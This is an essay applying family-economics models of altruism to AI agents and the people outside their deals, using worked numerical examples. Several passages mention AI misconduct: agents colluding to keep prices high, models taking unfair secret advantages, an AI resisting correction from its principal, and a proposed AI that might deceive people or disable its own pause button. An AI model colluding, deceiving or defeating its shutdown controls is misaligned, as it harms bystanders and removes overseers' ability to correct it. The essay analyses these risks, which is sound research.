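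Dijkstra mentions a similar distinction in an earlier version of the paper. Pollak had argued that Becker's altruist reaches her first best only by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer that specifies both the recipient's action and the gift. The economist Donald Cox added that this works only if the recipient prefers accepting to refusing. Otherwise, the altruist has to offer just enough to get agreement, which Cox calls exchange rather than altruism. Ben would accept 60 for working if refusing left him with nothing, but not if it left him with 50, so whoever sets the payment for refusal has most of the bargaining power.

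Conditional promises can also help when Ana's ordinary gift is too small to restrain anyone. Suppose she has 70 and Ben has 30, and he can gain 5 by doing something that leaves her with 20 less. She would normally give him nothing. If she promises him 6 for refraining, he has 36 instead of 35, and she has 64 instead of 50. But she is then paying him because he can hurt her. A neighbour who had never thought of diverting her water gets nothing, and others who hear about the arrangement have a reason to look for ways to cause damage.

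Promises of rewards for useful work don't have this drawback, and in at least one model, recipients gain from them. Miquel-Florensa (2013), in *Dynamic contractual incentives in the face of a Samaritans's dilemma*, studies a recipient who can invest the money in a project or spend it all. The best contract keeps the same terms over time. Given how much the recipient values the project, the recipient is always better off signing. This is not generally true of contracts that try to control hidden or tempting behaviour.

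Any such promise is hard to write down beforehand. Some wealthy families set up trusts that pay an heir a dollar for every dollar they earn. This rewards work, but it gives nothing to an heir who is too ill to work or who leaves a job to look after a sick child, and whoever wrote the terms may no longer be alive to change them.

### Saving less because help is coming

Bergstrom points out that Becker's theorem can also fail when people choose between spending now and spending later. Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, extended Becker's model from one period to two and found that a parent's altruism can then produce the same inefficiency Buchanan described. According to the abstract of their 1986 version, children may consume too much early on because doing so increases what their parents give them later.

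Suppose Ben has 60 this year and will earn nothing next year, while Ana will have 60 next year. There is no interest, and Ana can borrow to give early. Ben's private utility is the sum of the logarithms of what he spends in each year, and Ana again maximises ln x_P + v_B. If she waits until next year, she will divide whatever they have left equally. Ben therefore keeps only half of anything he saves, so he does best by saving nothing.

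| Ana's choice | Ben spends this year | Ben spends next year | Ana keeps | Ben's v | Ana's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 60 | 30 | 30 | 7.50 | 10.90 |
| Fixes next year's gift at 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 7.38 | 11.07 |
| Fixes next year's gift at 30 | 45 | 45 | 30 | 7.61 | 11.01 |
| Gives 20 now | 60 | 30 | 30 | 7.50 | 10.90 |
| Gives 26 now | 43 | 43 | 34 | 7.52 | 11.05 |

The rows with fixed gifts follow the same pattern as the work example. A gift of 20 gives Ana her first best at Ben's expense, and a gift of 30 leaves both better off than waiting. Ana ends up giving 30 if she waits, so promising 30 regardless of Ben's savings costs her no more than waiting, and he saves 15 because he will keep all of it.

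Giving early is different from committing, because Ana is still free to give more later. If she gives Ben 20 now, he spends 60, arrives next year with 20, and gets another 10 from her. The early gift works only when it is large enough to make a later one unlikely. If she gives him 26 now, he would have to overspend by so much to qualify for more help that he prefers to save 43 and live on that.

Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, analyse the same kind of free riding between two people who care about each other, between a welfare office and its client, and between two units of an organisation. For organisations, they connect it to the "soft budget constraint", János Kornai's term for a unit overspending because it expects someone to cover the loss. For individuals, they suggest that compulsory social security might reduce the problem. A law that made Ben save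 20 would give Ana her first best, with 40 in every column. Ben would vote against it if he could count on her help, because his v would fall from 7.50 to 7.38.

These models show what a selfish person with foresight would do, but it is less settled whether people really behave this way. ProMarket describes the dilemma as very common in families, social programmes and foreign aid, but says the evidence is not always clear. Someone who expects help may still save out of pride or because they doubt the help will come.

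### What an AI can bind, watch and do at once

The economic models assume human altruists, so their application to AI is an inference.

An AI could be the delegate that Schmidtchen recommends, but direct alignment makes this difficult. When Ben has stayed idle and has only 40, Ana wants him to have 50, so an AI that serves her current preferences will send him 10. To commit through her AI, she has to tell it beforehand to ignore what she will want later. The AI then has to treat the Ana who set the policy as its principal and her later attempts to change it as interference. An AI that refuses correction from the person it works for is obviously dangerous, so it would be safer to bind a particular payment than the whole system. Ben must also believe that the commitment will hold, so locking the AI changes nothing if Ana can still send him 10 from her own bank account.

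Speed and constant monitoring make an AI very good at moving last, which strengthens the effects described by both the rotten kid theorem and the Samaritan's dilemma. When Ben diverts water, the AI can reduce Ana's gift to him within the hour, so he has little to gain. But when he empties his savings account, the AI can refill it just as quickly. If Ana were responding herself, slowly and inattentively, Ben would be unsure whether help was coming and would have more reason to save.

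An AI that can both bind itself and observe what people do can commit first and also respond last. It could publish a schedule of what Ana will pay for each action, then pay once Ben has acted. This works in all four cases above, including the canal, provided the AI can tell what Ben did.

That requires more information than Becker's theorem does, because the AI has to know why incomes changed. It must distinguish a canal that Ben neglected from one that a flood destroyed, and idleness from illness, or it will penalize someone who is too ill to work. An AI with access to Ben's location or medical records could do this well, but he might reasonably refuse to share them.

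A schedule can also give Ana far more power over Ben than waiting would. She could pay him nothing for refusing and get him to work for much less than he wants. To prevent this, the AI must never pay a bystander less for refusing than Ana would have given without a commitment. Ben then gets at least 50 if he stays idle, and he works only if working leaves him better off. In the work example, this limit lowers Ana's U only slightly, from 7.89 to 7.87. To get Ben to work, she has to leave him with just over 67.5, including the 20 he earns himself, so she keeps about 52 instead of 60.

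The limit needs a different baseline if the AI can take from bystanders as well as give to them. Suppose Ben has 30 and, without a commitment, Ana's AI would take 10 of it because she prefers a division that leaves him with 20. The AI could then promise to let him keep the 10 in return for his work, and stay within the limit. To rule this out, the limit has to ensure that if Ben refuses, he has at least what he would have had if Ana had never had the AI.

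## Check for other principals with their own AI systems

So far, only Ana has had an AI. If Carla, who farms on the same river, gets one too, results that hold for a single altruist can fail. This can happen whether the two women both wish Ben well or are rivals.

### Two people who would both like Ben to have more

Ana and Carla each have 100, in thousands of dollars, and Ben has only what they give him. Each maximises

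ln x_i + 0.5 ln x_B,

where x_i is what she keeps and x_B is the sum of the two gifts. Neither cares about the other.

If Ana and Carla act separately, each gives 20, so Ben gets 40. Ana stops there because the 1/80 of utility she would lose by giving another unit equals the 0.5/40 she would gain through Ben. But that unit would also give Carla 0.5/40, which Ana's formula doesn't include. If they agree to count this effect, each gives 33.3 and all three end up with 66.7. U rises from 6.23 to 6.30 for both Ana and Carla, and Ben gains 26.7.

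Ben's welfare is a public good for the two of them, because both benefit when either one helps him. The problem gets worse as more people care about him.

| Principals with 100 each | Each gives, acting alone | Ben gets | Ben would get by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 47.6 | 333 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 49.8 | 3,333 |

The last column makes more sense if Ben stands for a whole village, and the arithmetic is the same if each principal spreads her weight equally over its residents. A single principal with 200 and the same formula would give 66.7 without any agreement. Ben therefore receives 26.7 less when the wealth is split between two people who can't coordinate, although the split also protects him if one of them turns out not to care.

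Harold Hochman and James Rodgers set out the underlying argument in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969). If taxpayers care about the poor, and each would otherwise leave the giving to others, a tax that pays for transfers can make the taxpayers themselves better off. Peter Warr added in 1982 that a small tax has no effect when everyone already gives. If a government takes 10 from each woman and hands it to Ben, each cuts her own gift from 20 to 10. Ben gains only if the tax exceeds 20 each.

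Warm glow weakens the argument. If Ana and Carla valued their own gifts instead of Ben's income, so that each maximised ln x_i + 0.5 ln g_i, each would give 33.3 whatever the other did. Real donors seem to have some of this motive. James Andreoni pointed out in 1988 that if donors with similar preferences cared only about the recipients, only the richest people in a large population would give, but many people of ordinary means give too. The effect of AI also depends on the motive. An AI that tracks everyone's gifts could cut Ana's as soon as Carla's arrives, as a principal who cares only about the result would want.

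An agreement can also fail because one party gains by breaking it. If Ana gives the agreed 33.3, Carla does best by giving only 11.1. Carla's U then rises to 6.38, while Ana's falls to 6.10, lower than it would have been without an agreement. An AI perfectly aligned with Carla's preferences would tell her to break the agreement unless it was binding.

AI agents might write binding agreements themselves, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests language models that do so in a bargaining task. The models performed poorly when the parties' positions were unequal. Inequality also makes the donors' problem harder. If Carla has only 40, she gives nothing and Ana gives 33.3. Both would gain if Ana gave 43.3 and Carla gave 6, but many other combinations would also benefit both, and each woman has a reason to hold out for a different one.

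One result for a single altruist still holds when both women give to Ben. Each woman ends up with 40% of what the three of them have, and Ben gets 20%. If Ana gained 5 by costing Carla 20, the total would fall from 200 to 185, and Ana would end up with 74 instead of 80. Carla would give Ben less, and Ana would make up part of the difference. Ana therefore has a reason not to harm Carla, even though she doesn't care about her. In 1988, Douglas Bernheim and Kyle Bagwell noticed that chains of these links through shared recipients would connect almost everyone and make most public policy irrelevant, which they took as a reason to doubt the model.

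### Perfect servants, bad results

Ana and Carla at least agree about Ben, but other principals may want different things. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a general model of such cases. Each principal has one AI agent and leaves every action to it. One table of payoffs shows how much each agent likes each outcome, and a second shows the same for the principals.

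In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion reduces its value to 3 each, and if both take the beach road, they get nothing. Suppose the passengers' preferences match the cars'. The motorway is then better for each passenger whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the beach road, each passenger would average 4.

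The loss can be much larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and makes no mistakes, the only equilibrium can cost the principals almost the whole range between their best and worst possible payoffs. (In an equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing its own choice alone.) Two pumps on the river show how:

| | Carla's AI pumps gently | Carla's AI pumps hard |
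|---|---|---|
| Ana's AI pumps gently | 99 each | Ana 0, Carla 100 |
| Ana's AI pumps hard | Ana 100, Carla 0 | 1 each |

Pumping hard always gains an AI's own principal 1, so both AIs do it, and each woman gets 1 instead of 99.

Sourbut and colleagues separate four things that affect how principals fare. Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. Individual capability is the share of the attainable payoff that the agent gets, given what the others do. Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are. Collective capability is how well the agents avoid the losses that their separate incentives would cause, whether through promises, communication or shared norms. Any of the four can be high while the others are low.

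Their main inequality limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall short of the best average available. The limit is the sum of four terms:

- the mismatch between agents and their principals;
- the cost of the agents' individual mistakes;
- the gains from cooperation that the agents fail to collect;
- a remainder that arises when the agents, in cooperating, weigh the principals differently from the way the welfare measure does.

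With perfect alignment and no mistakes, only the third term applies to the pumps. It can be as large as 98 if the AIs don't cooperate at all, and at most 9.8 if their collective capability is 0.9.

In simulations, Sourbut and colleagues generated 25 random games at each setting, varying one of four measures and holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because such small games leave little to coordinate. The games were random payoff tables with no actual AI systems in them, so they provide little evidence about which measure is weakest in practice.

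Goodwill between the principals can help. Treat the numbers in the pump table as incomes, and suppose each woman values a dollar of the other's income at a fraction *a* of a dollar of her own. Pumping hard gains her 1 while the other woman loses 99, so both AIs pump gently once *a* exceeds about 0.01. With the cars, taking a crowded motorway gains one passenger 1 while the other loses 3, so *a* has to exceed a third for the AIs to avoid it. A little goodwill is enough when the harm is much larger than the gain. If the numbers already include the principals' goodwill, though, the AIs need some way to cooperate.

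Ben's welfare is not in this inequality, which includes only the welfare of people who have an AI agent. Two AIs that cooperate perfectly could raise Ana's and Carla's payoffs by drying out his farm.

### Competition in place of alignment

Rivalry among AI providers might help principals whose AIs are not well aligned. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who can choose among several AI models, each built by a provider with its own agenda. None of the models need be close to what she wants, but a mixture of their agendas must be. Formally, there must be weights w_i, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

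|w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + ... + w_kU_k + c − U| ≤ ε

for everything the user might do and every state of the world. U is the user's utility, U_i is provider i's, and ε is the largest error.

Their example is a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Each adviser favours both good treatment and its sponsor's drugs. Because an extra sale for one company is a lost sale for another, the biases cancel in the average if all the relevant companies take part, leaving only the doctor's concern for her patients.

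In one version of the model, the providers fix how their AIs will behave, and the user tries them all and picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium she does at least as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI, minus 2ε. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose she did worse than that. Any provider could then win her custom by offering the perfectly aligned AI.
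2. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing so, which means every provider likes the present outcome at least as much.
3. The weighted average of the providers' utilities is therefore at least as high now as it would be with the aligned AI.
4. That average tracks the user's own utility to within ε at both outcomes, so she can't be more than 2ε worse off now. This contradicts step 1.

A similar guarantee holds if she consults all the AIs together, provided that a perfectly aligned one could have shown her the best action.

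The experiments mostly test whether suitable weights exist. In one, 100 versions of a language model rated films, each using a differently worded prompt. The best weighted combination matched average human ratings with about 75% less squared error than the best single version. The reduction was about 52% for 1,000 ethical scenarios, but there a prompted language model stood in for the human. The weights matter, because a simple average did badly and, for films, did worse than the best single version. Combinations of nine language models also matched real people's answers to opinion polls better than any single model did.

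Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second provider usually helped her a lot. But the theory assumes that providers reach an equilibrium, which is hard even to compute, and that the user draws the right conclusions from the AIs' answers.

None of this protects bystanders, because the model has one user, or many who all want the same thing, and competition gives them what they want. In the river example, Ben gets the same as when Ana's AI served her perfectly, which is 45 if she has her usual goodwill and 20 if she is selfish.

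Competition may even remove a protection Ben had. Suppose one vendor's AI refuses to hoard water because of the people downstream, while another's is biased towards hoarding. If these leanings cancel out on average, a selfish Ana gets the hoarding she wants. If every vendor's AI refuses for the same reason, no mixture of the vendors' agendas comes close to what Ana wants. The theorem's condition then fails because ε is large, so its guarantee to Ana is weak and Ben is safer.

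### AI agents that trade for different people

Companies already use AI agents to deal with outsiders. Walmart, for example, uses them to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) explains that such an agent has to keep its principal's secrets and hold firm under pressure, because the person it talks to may flatter it or invent an emergency. The danger for bystanders is that an agent trained to resist these tactics may mistake an honest objection for one.

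In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, with no human involvement once trading began. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, each person was randomly assigned either a stronger model, Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did.

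People on the losing side didn't notice, and rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 favours neither party. Of the 28 people who had each model once in these two runs, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. If instructions to be kind have as little effect, how the other party fares may depend more on which model a principal uses than on the principal's goodwill. The stakes were small and the traders were colleagues, but a later experiment also found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

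That experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books after a five-minute chat with each owner. The agents' rankings of the books matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Financial Times, some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would go home with one. If the owners would have minded, these agents failed at direct alignment but did other people some good.

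*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) replaces the rival agents with a single neutral agent that talks to both sides in confidence and owes duties to both. The agent proposes a new deal, which takes effect only if both sides accept. Each side can protect itself by refusing, but people outside the negotiation have no right to refuse.

### What happens to people outside the deal

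The trading experiments measured outcomes only for the traders. Pricing experiments are more informative about third parties, because other people pay the prices that the firms' agents set. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models set prices for competing firms. Agents that put enough weight on future profits learned to keep prices above the competitive level, by 36% with three firms, 11% with four and 3% with five.

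Each agent serves its own firm well and cooperates with the other agents, as the delegation model recommends for the principals' sake. The same ability to cooperate would let Ana's and Carla's AIs raise Ben's gift from 40 to 66.7. Cooperation among AIs helps bystanders when the principals share some goodwill towards them, but it can hurt them when the principals mainly share an interest in the bystanders' money.

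Variety among the agents may give buyers some protection. In the same experiments, collusion collapsed when language models faced agents that used Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that mixing different language models does not reliably prevent collusion. Firms could therefore still end up overcharging even if each uses a language model from a different company.

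The models themselves also seem unreliable at refusing unfair advantages. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered twelve language models an advantage at other participants' expense and found that acceptance was widespread, even when the offer openly called the advantage unfair. Models that refused that version accepted the same offer when it was worded neutrally.

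Changing the agents' goals affects market outcomes. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which expert sellers can cheat less-informed customers. In one-off dealings, only agents that valued efficiency reached the highest possible total payoff, about $6 per person per round. When self-interested sellers dealt with customers repeatedly, the total rose well above its one-off level, but at the customers' expense.

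A buyer who wants compensation must first show who caused the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's order can affect a rival's revenue or a worker's safety, though neither the rival nor the worker agreed to let the agent act. It adds that liability works only if a record ties the harm to a particular decision. If three pricing agents each respond to the other two, even a complete record may not show which one raised the price.

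## Choose what to change when a condition fails

When an AI serves its principal well but still harms third parties, we can change the principal's instructions, the rules around the AI or the AI's own goal. The right change depends on the cause of the harm. A cash gift solves the problem when the principal is paternalistic, but it doesn't help people the principal doesn't care about. A legal minimum income protects Ben if Ana is indifferent to him, but it may also give him less reason to work.

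### When the principal is paternalistic

The usual remedy is to give bystanders resources they can spend as they like, or to ask them what they want. An AI can do both by offering a choice. Suppose Ana would give Ben either 20 units of the health good or 10 in cash. The goods are worth about 13 in cash to him, so he takes them. If she would instead give 14 in cash, he takes the cash. The choice can't leave him worse off than the goods alone, as long as offering it doesn't make Ana less generous. It might, since the donors who could give nicotine patches gave 40% more than those who could give money.

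If Ana also has power over what Ben already owns, a choice of gifts is not enough. Her AI then needs a rule that it may add to his options but not remove any without his agreement. In the rare case where Ana is right that Ben is about to harm himself, this rule prevents the AI from removing the harmful option unless he agrees, though Ana can still warn him.

### When the principal cares too little

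Imposing minimum protections for Ben from outside is safer than having the AI try to make Ana care more about him, because an AI that tries to change its principal's feelings is itself dangerous. Korinek and Balwit name four kinds of tool for this: social norms, laws, markets and architecture.

Norms work through disapproval. Employees, customers and shareholders can press a company to stop doing what they consider wrong. Korinek and Balwit think economists underrate this pressure, but they note that it affects companies and governments only through the people who work for them. If AI agents replace many of those people, the pressure may weaken.

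Laws can ban a use of AI, require minimum standards, give harmed people a right to sue, or tax the harm. Bans suit uses whose harm outweighs any benefit. Taxes suit activities that society wants to reduce but not stop, and the revenue can go to the people harmed. In the river example, the table shows what Ana would earn from each plan under different rules.

| Rule | Hoard | Spare | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
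| No rule | 150 | 140 | 110 |
| Ana must top Ben up to 50, his income before the AI | 120 | 135 | 110 |
| Ana pays a tax equal to the amount Ben falls short of 90 | 80 | 95 | 110 |

With no rule, a selfish Ana hoards the water. If she is liable for Ben's losses, she leaves some for Ben, and he ends up with 50. With the tax, she shares, and he gets 90. Under either rule, she still earns more than the 80 she had without an AI. So even when Ana is selfish, the rules protect Ben at least as well as her goodwill did.

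Choosing between the rules means deciding who should get the gains from the AI, which economics alone can't settle. Each rule also has practical problems. To win damages, Ben has to prove that the AI, not a dry year, caused his loss. If 300 people downstream each lose $200, few will pay a lawyer. A tax covers small losses like these, but officials have to estimate them. If Ana must bring Ben up to 50 whatever he does, he has little reason to fix a broken pump. A court can avoid this by awarding what her water use would have cost a normally run farm.

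All of this requires someone to know how the AI affects other people. Korinek and Balwit point out that an operator may be unaware of a harm and have little reason to look for it. They suggest impact assessments modelled on the environmental assessments that governments require before anyone builds a highway or an oil pipeline.

Markets protect bystanders when customers refuse to buy from a harmful company, but the people harmed are often not its customers. Architecture, the physical or technical design of a system, can be more dependable. A fixed gate on the river could always let enough water through for Ben to earn 50. Nobody would have to prove anything afterwards, but in a drought the gate would still send him water that would be worth far more on Ana's land.

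Korinek and Balwit also want some rules to apply directly to AI systems. These rules would restrain an operator who ignores society's norms and help a well-meaning one who has set up the system badly. Some rules may become easier to enforce. For example, it is easier to establish whether a lending algorithm is biased than it was to establish whether individual loan officers were.

### When incentives are bad or principals get in each other's way

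If Ben has a reason to stay idle or to damage Ana's land, she can promise to pay him based on what he does. Such promises are better at encouraging useful work than at discouraging harm, and they require her AI to monitor him.

Several principals who all care about Ben can agree to give him more. Ana and Carla, for example, could each give 33.3 instead of 20, but either could gain by breaking a simple agreement. A better agreement has each woman name an amount, and both pay the smaller of the two. If Carla names 11.1, Ana also pays only 11.1, and Carla ends up worse off than if both had paid 33.3. Naming 33.3 is best for each of them whatever the other does. Both must be bound to the formula beforehand, and it needs adjusting if one is much richer.

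Principals can also gain from agreements that harm bystanders, as when pricing agents keep prices high. If Ana's and Carla's AIs agree on how much water to pump, Ben needs a right to object before the agreement takes effect.

### Duties that developers write into their models

Developers can require their models to treat bystanders decently whoever the principal is. In the die-roll experiments, AI models carried out most requests for full cheating, while most human agents refused. Such a requirement could restore some of the protection that bystanders lose when AI models replace human agents.

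Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. According to The Decoder, it distinguishes three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and end users. Under the document, Claude should also keep using good judgment about the interests of others. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing it.

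OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The 2025 edition's aims include preventing serious harm to users or others. It also tells the assistant not to adopt goals of its own, such as enforcing morality. Anthropic therefore leaves more to the model's judgment about other people, while OpenAI is more wary of a model that acts on moral aims nobody gave it.

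Both companies' rules limit what the AI will do for its principal. They are most useful against serious or dishonest harm, and probably wouldn't settle whether Ana's AI may lawfully leave Ben with 45 when he used to have 50. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A bystander usually can't tell which model the principal is using, or what rules it follows.

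### Goals that include bystanders

A more ambitious remedy is to give bystanders some weight in what the AI maximises. Yang and colleagues, whose study first appeared as *When Empowerment Disempowers*, provide some evidence on what the user loses as a result.

The first two goals tested ignored the bystander. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment, or control over where they end up. The other worked out what the user was trying to reach and helped them get there. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, out of 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

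| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Pursued the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of goal made no significant difference when the assistant could only move boxes beside it, but it made a large difference when the assistant could do more. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop them. Some of the harm came from neglect. When a bystander started trapped in a corner, the assistant left them there because the user's goal never appeared in that spot.

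In a preliminary test on 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues then had an assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. In those 106, the joint goal raised the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and made no significant difference the rest of the time. But users achieved significantly less of what they wanted.

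Equal weights give third parties much more weight than most principals would choose. If the AI instead used the principal's own goodwill weight, it would be directly aligned with a principal who has some goodwill. With any higher weight, the principal loses something, so someone else has to justify that weight.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that serves no one in particular. It doesn't try to learn what people want. It tries to increase their power to achieve whatever they might want, and cares most about those who have the least. A person's power is

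W = log₂ X, where X = Σ (probability of achieving each possible goal)².

Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has an X of 8 and a power of 3 bits. Because the probabilities are squared, X is higher when outcomes are more reliable. A choice between two certain outcomes gives an X of 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in total, gives an X of 1.

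With Heitzig and Potham's preferred settings, the AI at any moment favours a lower total of 1/X across everyone. Suppose Ana has eight sure options and Ben has two, so the total is 1/8 + 1/2, or 0.625. The AI would reject a plan that gave Ana 1,000 options and left Ben with one, because the total would rise to 1.001. If Ana already has at least two options, no gain to her could make up for reducing Ben's options from two to one.

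That protection is weaker when more people are affected, because the gains of several people can together outweigh one person's loss. If Carla and Dina each went from 2 options to 100, the total would fall by 0.98, which is more than the 0.5 added by Ben's loss.

Heitzig and Potham also give the AI a reason to make its behaviour predictable. In their design, the AI assumes people will prepare for the worst thing it hasn't ruled out doing, so it can increase people's power by making binding promises, such as to label its buttons correctly.

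The main attraction for bystanders is that the AI makes no assumption about what they ought to want. But the evidence is thin. In the only learning experiment, a simulated robot had to help one person past a locked door without knowing where that person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. The experiment included no bystander, so the predictions about sharing power between people come from analysis alone.

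Such an AI would serve Ana poorly. If each person's power in bits rose in proportion to their money, the AI would prefer to divide money equally between her and Ben.

### Standards set by the people affected

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of its principal's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate and agree on those standards. People already accept similar standards for lawyers and estate agents, who work for one side but may not lie to the other.

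This avoids having to combine everyone's preferences into a single ranking. Ana and Ben may disagree about what makes a good life and still agree on how an irrigation AI should behave in a drought. Korinek and Balwit note that smaller groups usually agree on more, so the farmers on one river could adopt more detailed standards than a whole country could.

The standard the farmers agree on will depend on what happens if they fail to agree. If Ana's AI may then hoard the water, Ben should accept any standard that leaves him more than 20. If the AI must stay off, he can hold out for at least 50. Organised groups will also have more say than scattered ones, and some of the people affected, such as future residents, can't take part in the negotiation. Negotiated standards therefore need a fair starting point set by someone other than the negotiators.

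### Whether people would choose an AI that serves everyone

The main objection to all these goals is commercial. People generally want the workers they hire to work for them, so a worker who served all of humanity would have a harder time finding a job. The same should be true of AI. If one company sells an AI that weighs Ben's interests and another sells one that serves Ana alone, Ana will probably buy the second. People might still accept an AI that obeys the law, but that is a much lower standard than caring about everyone.

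*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a market of this kind, in which a village has two genies. Westly makes each wisher feel that their wish came true, whether or not it did, and ignores the harm to others. Eastly considers the harm first and may change the wish or refuse it. The model assumes that villagers eventually notice when a wish wasn't really granted, that they talk to one another, and that their shared memory of harm never fades. The villagers' resources run down with every wish, so they have limited time to learn.

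Villagers occasionally compare genies and tend to switch to the one that seems better. Eastly's apparent advantage is

D + W − E(1 − s) − (M − Cs).

D is how much more useful Eastly is than Westly to the wisher personally, and it can be negative. W is how much villagers value Eastly's prevention of harm to others. E is how much newcomers underrate Eastly, and M is how much Westly exaggerates its own results. C is how much of that exaggeration other people's experience can correct. The share of villagers who have learned from this experience is s. We assume s is the same for both genies.

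In one of Lewis-Sandy's main cases, D is −0.1, W is 1, E is 0.3, M is 1 and C is 0.8. Eastly's advantage is 1.1s − 0.4, so Westly seems better by 0.4 when nobody has heard anything, and Eastly seems better by 0.7 when everybody has. If s rises in step with Eastly's share of the village, the tipping point is about 36%. Villagers tend to drift back to Westly below that share, and Eastly tends to take over above it.

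An AI that cares about others can therefore win even though it is slightly less useful to each buyer. But the result depends on W, which includes the villagers' own concern for one another. If W is 0, Eastly seems worse even to a fully informed village. W has to exceed 0.3 for Eastly to keep its users at all. In the model, Eastly is favoured in the long run only if the tipping point is below half, which requires W to exceed 0.85. If villagers count harm to others at 2% of its full value, Eastly has to prevent harm worth 15 times Westly's whole exaggeration for W to reach 0.3.

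The community can also be too small or too large. With a tipping point of 36%, the village needs at least eight people whose experience is independent. Its maximum size grows only with the logarithm of its resources, because larger groups take exponentially longer to tip. A worldwide market may therefore be too large, although its effective size is smaller if people all repeat the same stories.

The model includes no data on real users, and everyone harmed in it is also a customer who can complain to other customers. But Ben may have no AI and may never meet anyone who is choosing one. So the commercial objection still applies in the cases that matter most here, where buyers have little goodwill and the people harmed are outsiders.

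But people can support a rule they wouldn't follow alone. In the two-pump example, neither woman would buy a gentle AI, but both would vote for a law requiring gentle pumps because it would raise their payoffs from 1 to 99. Weak demand for considerate AI is therefore a reason to apply the same standard to every seller.

### An AI with its own view of others' good

An AI built to care about everyone could instead get their interests wrong. Korinek and Balwit's warning about the altruist who becomes a dictator applies to an AI as much as to its operator, and a single widely used AI would repeat the same mistake wherever it was used.

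Lewis-Sandy's model shows how this could happen without anyone noticing. Suppose the villagers care equally about deceit and greed, but they tell Eastly that they value honesty above everything, so it learns to measure only deceit. Eastly then grants a wish that reduces the harm from deceit by 1 and increases the harm from greed by 3. It measures a gain of 1, although the village is 2 worse off by the villagers' values. If the harm from greed appears slowly, the person who made the wish leaves satisfied because they haven't seen it yet.

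Once nearly everyone uses Eastly, there is nobody left to compare it with, and nothing in the model corrects the error. Lewis-Sandy finds that Eastly can win while doing this kind of harm only if it is much more useful to its users than Westly (D of at least about 0.8 when M is 1). The most worrying AI is therefore one that people find extremely useful but that is mistaken about what is good for others.

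Heitzig and Potham expect some similar behaviour from the AI they propose. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, and it might even disable its pause button if it judged itself very helpful.

These risks favour limiting what an AI may do to third parties over telling it to maximise everyone's welfare. If Ana's AI may not leave Ben with less than 50 without his consent, it doesn't need to know what is good for him, because he can decide that himself. He can also see when the AI has broken this rule, whereas he could hardly check whether it had maximised everyone's welfare.

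### A tenant, a trumpet and four neighbours

Maya's personal AI agent is negotiating her lease. She plays the trumpet and would like to practise until 11 at night, but the house rules require quiet after 9. The landlord is willing to exempt her. Four neighbouring households would hear her, and each would find this as bad as losing $30 a month. Maya values a dollar to a neighbour as much as 5 cents to herself. The figures below are in dollars a month, compared with the ordinary lease.

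| Lease | Maya | Neighbours together | Total | Maya's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet after 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late practice | +60 | −120 | −60 | +54 |
| Late practice with sound panels | +35 | −20 | +15 | +34 |
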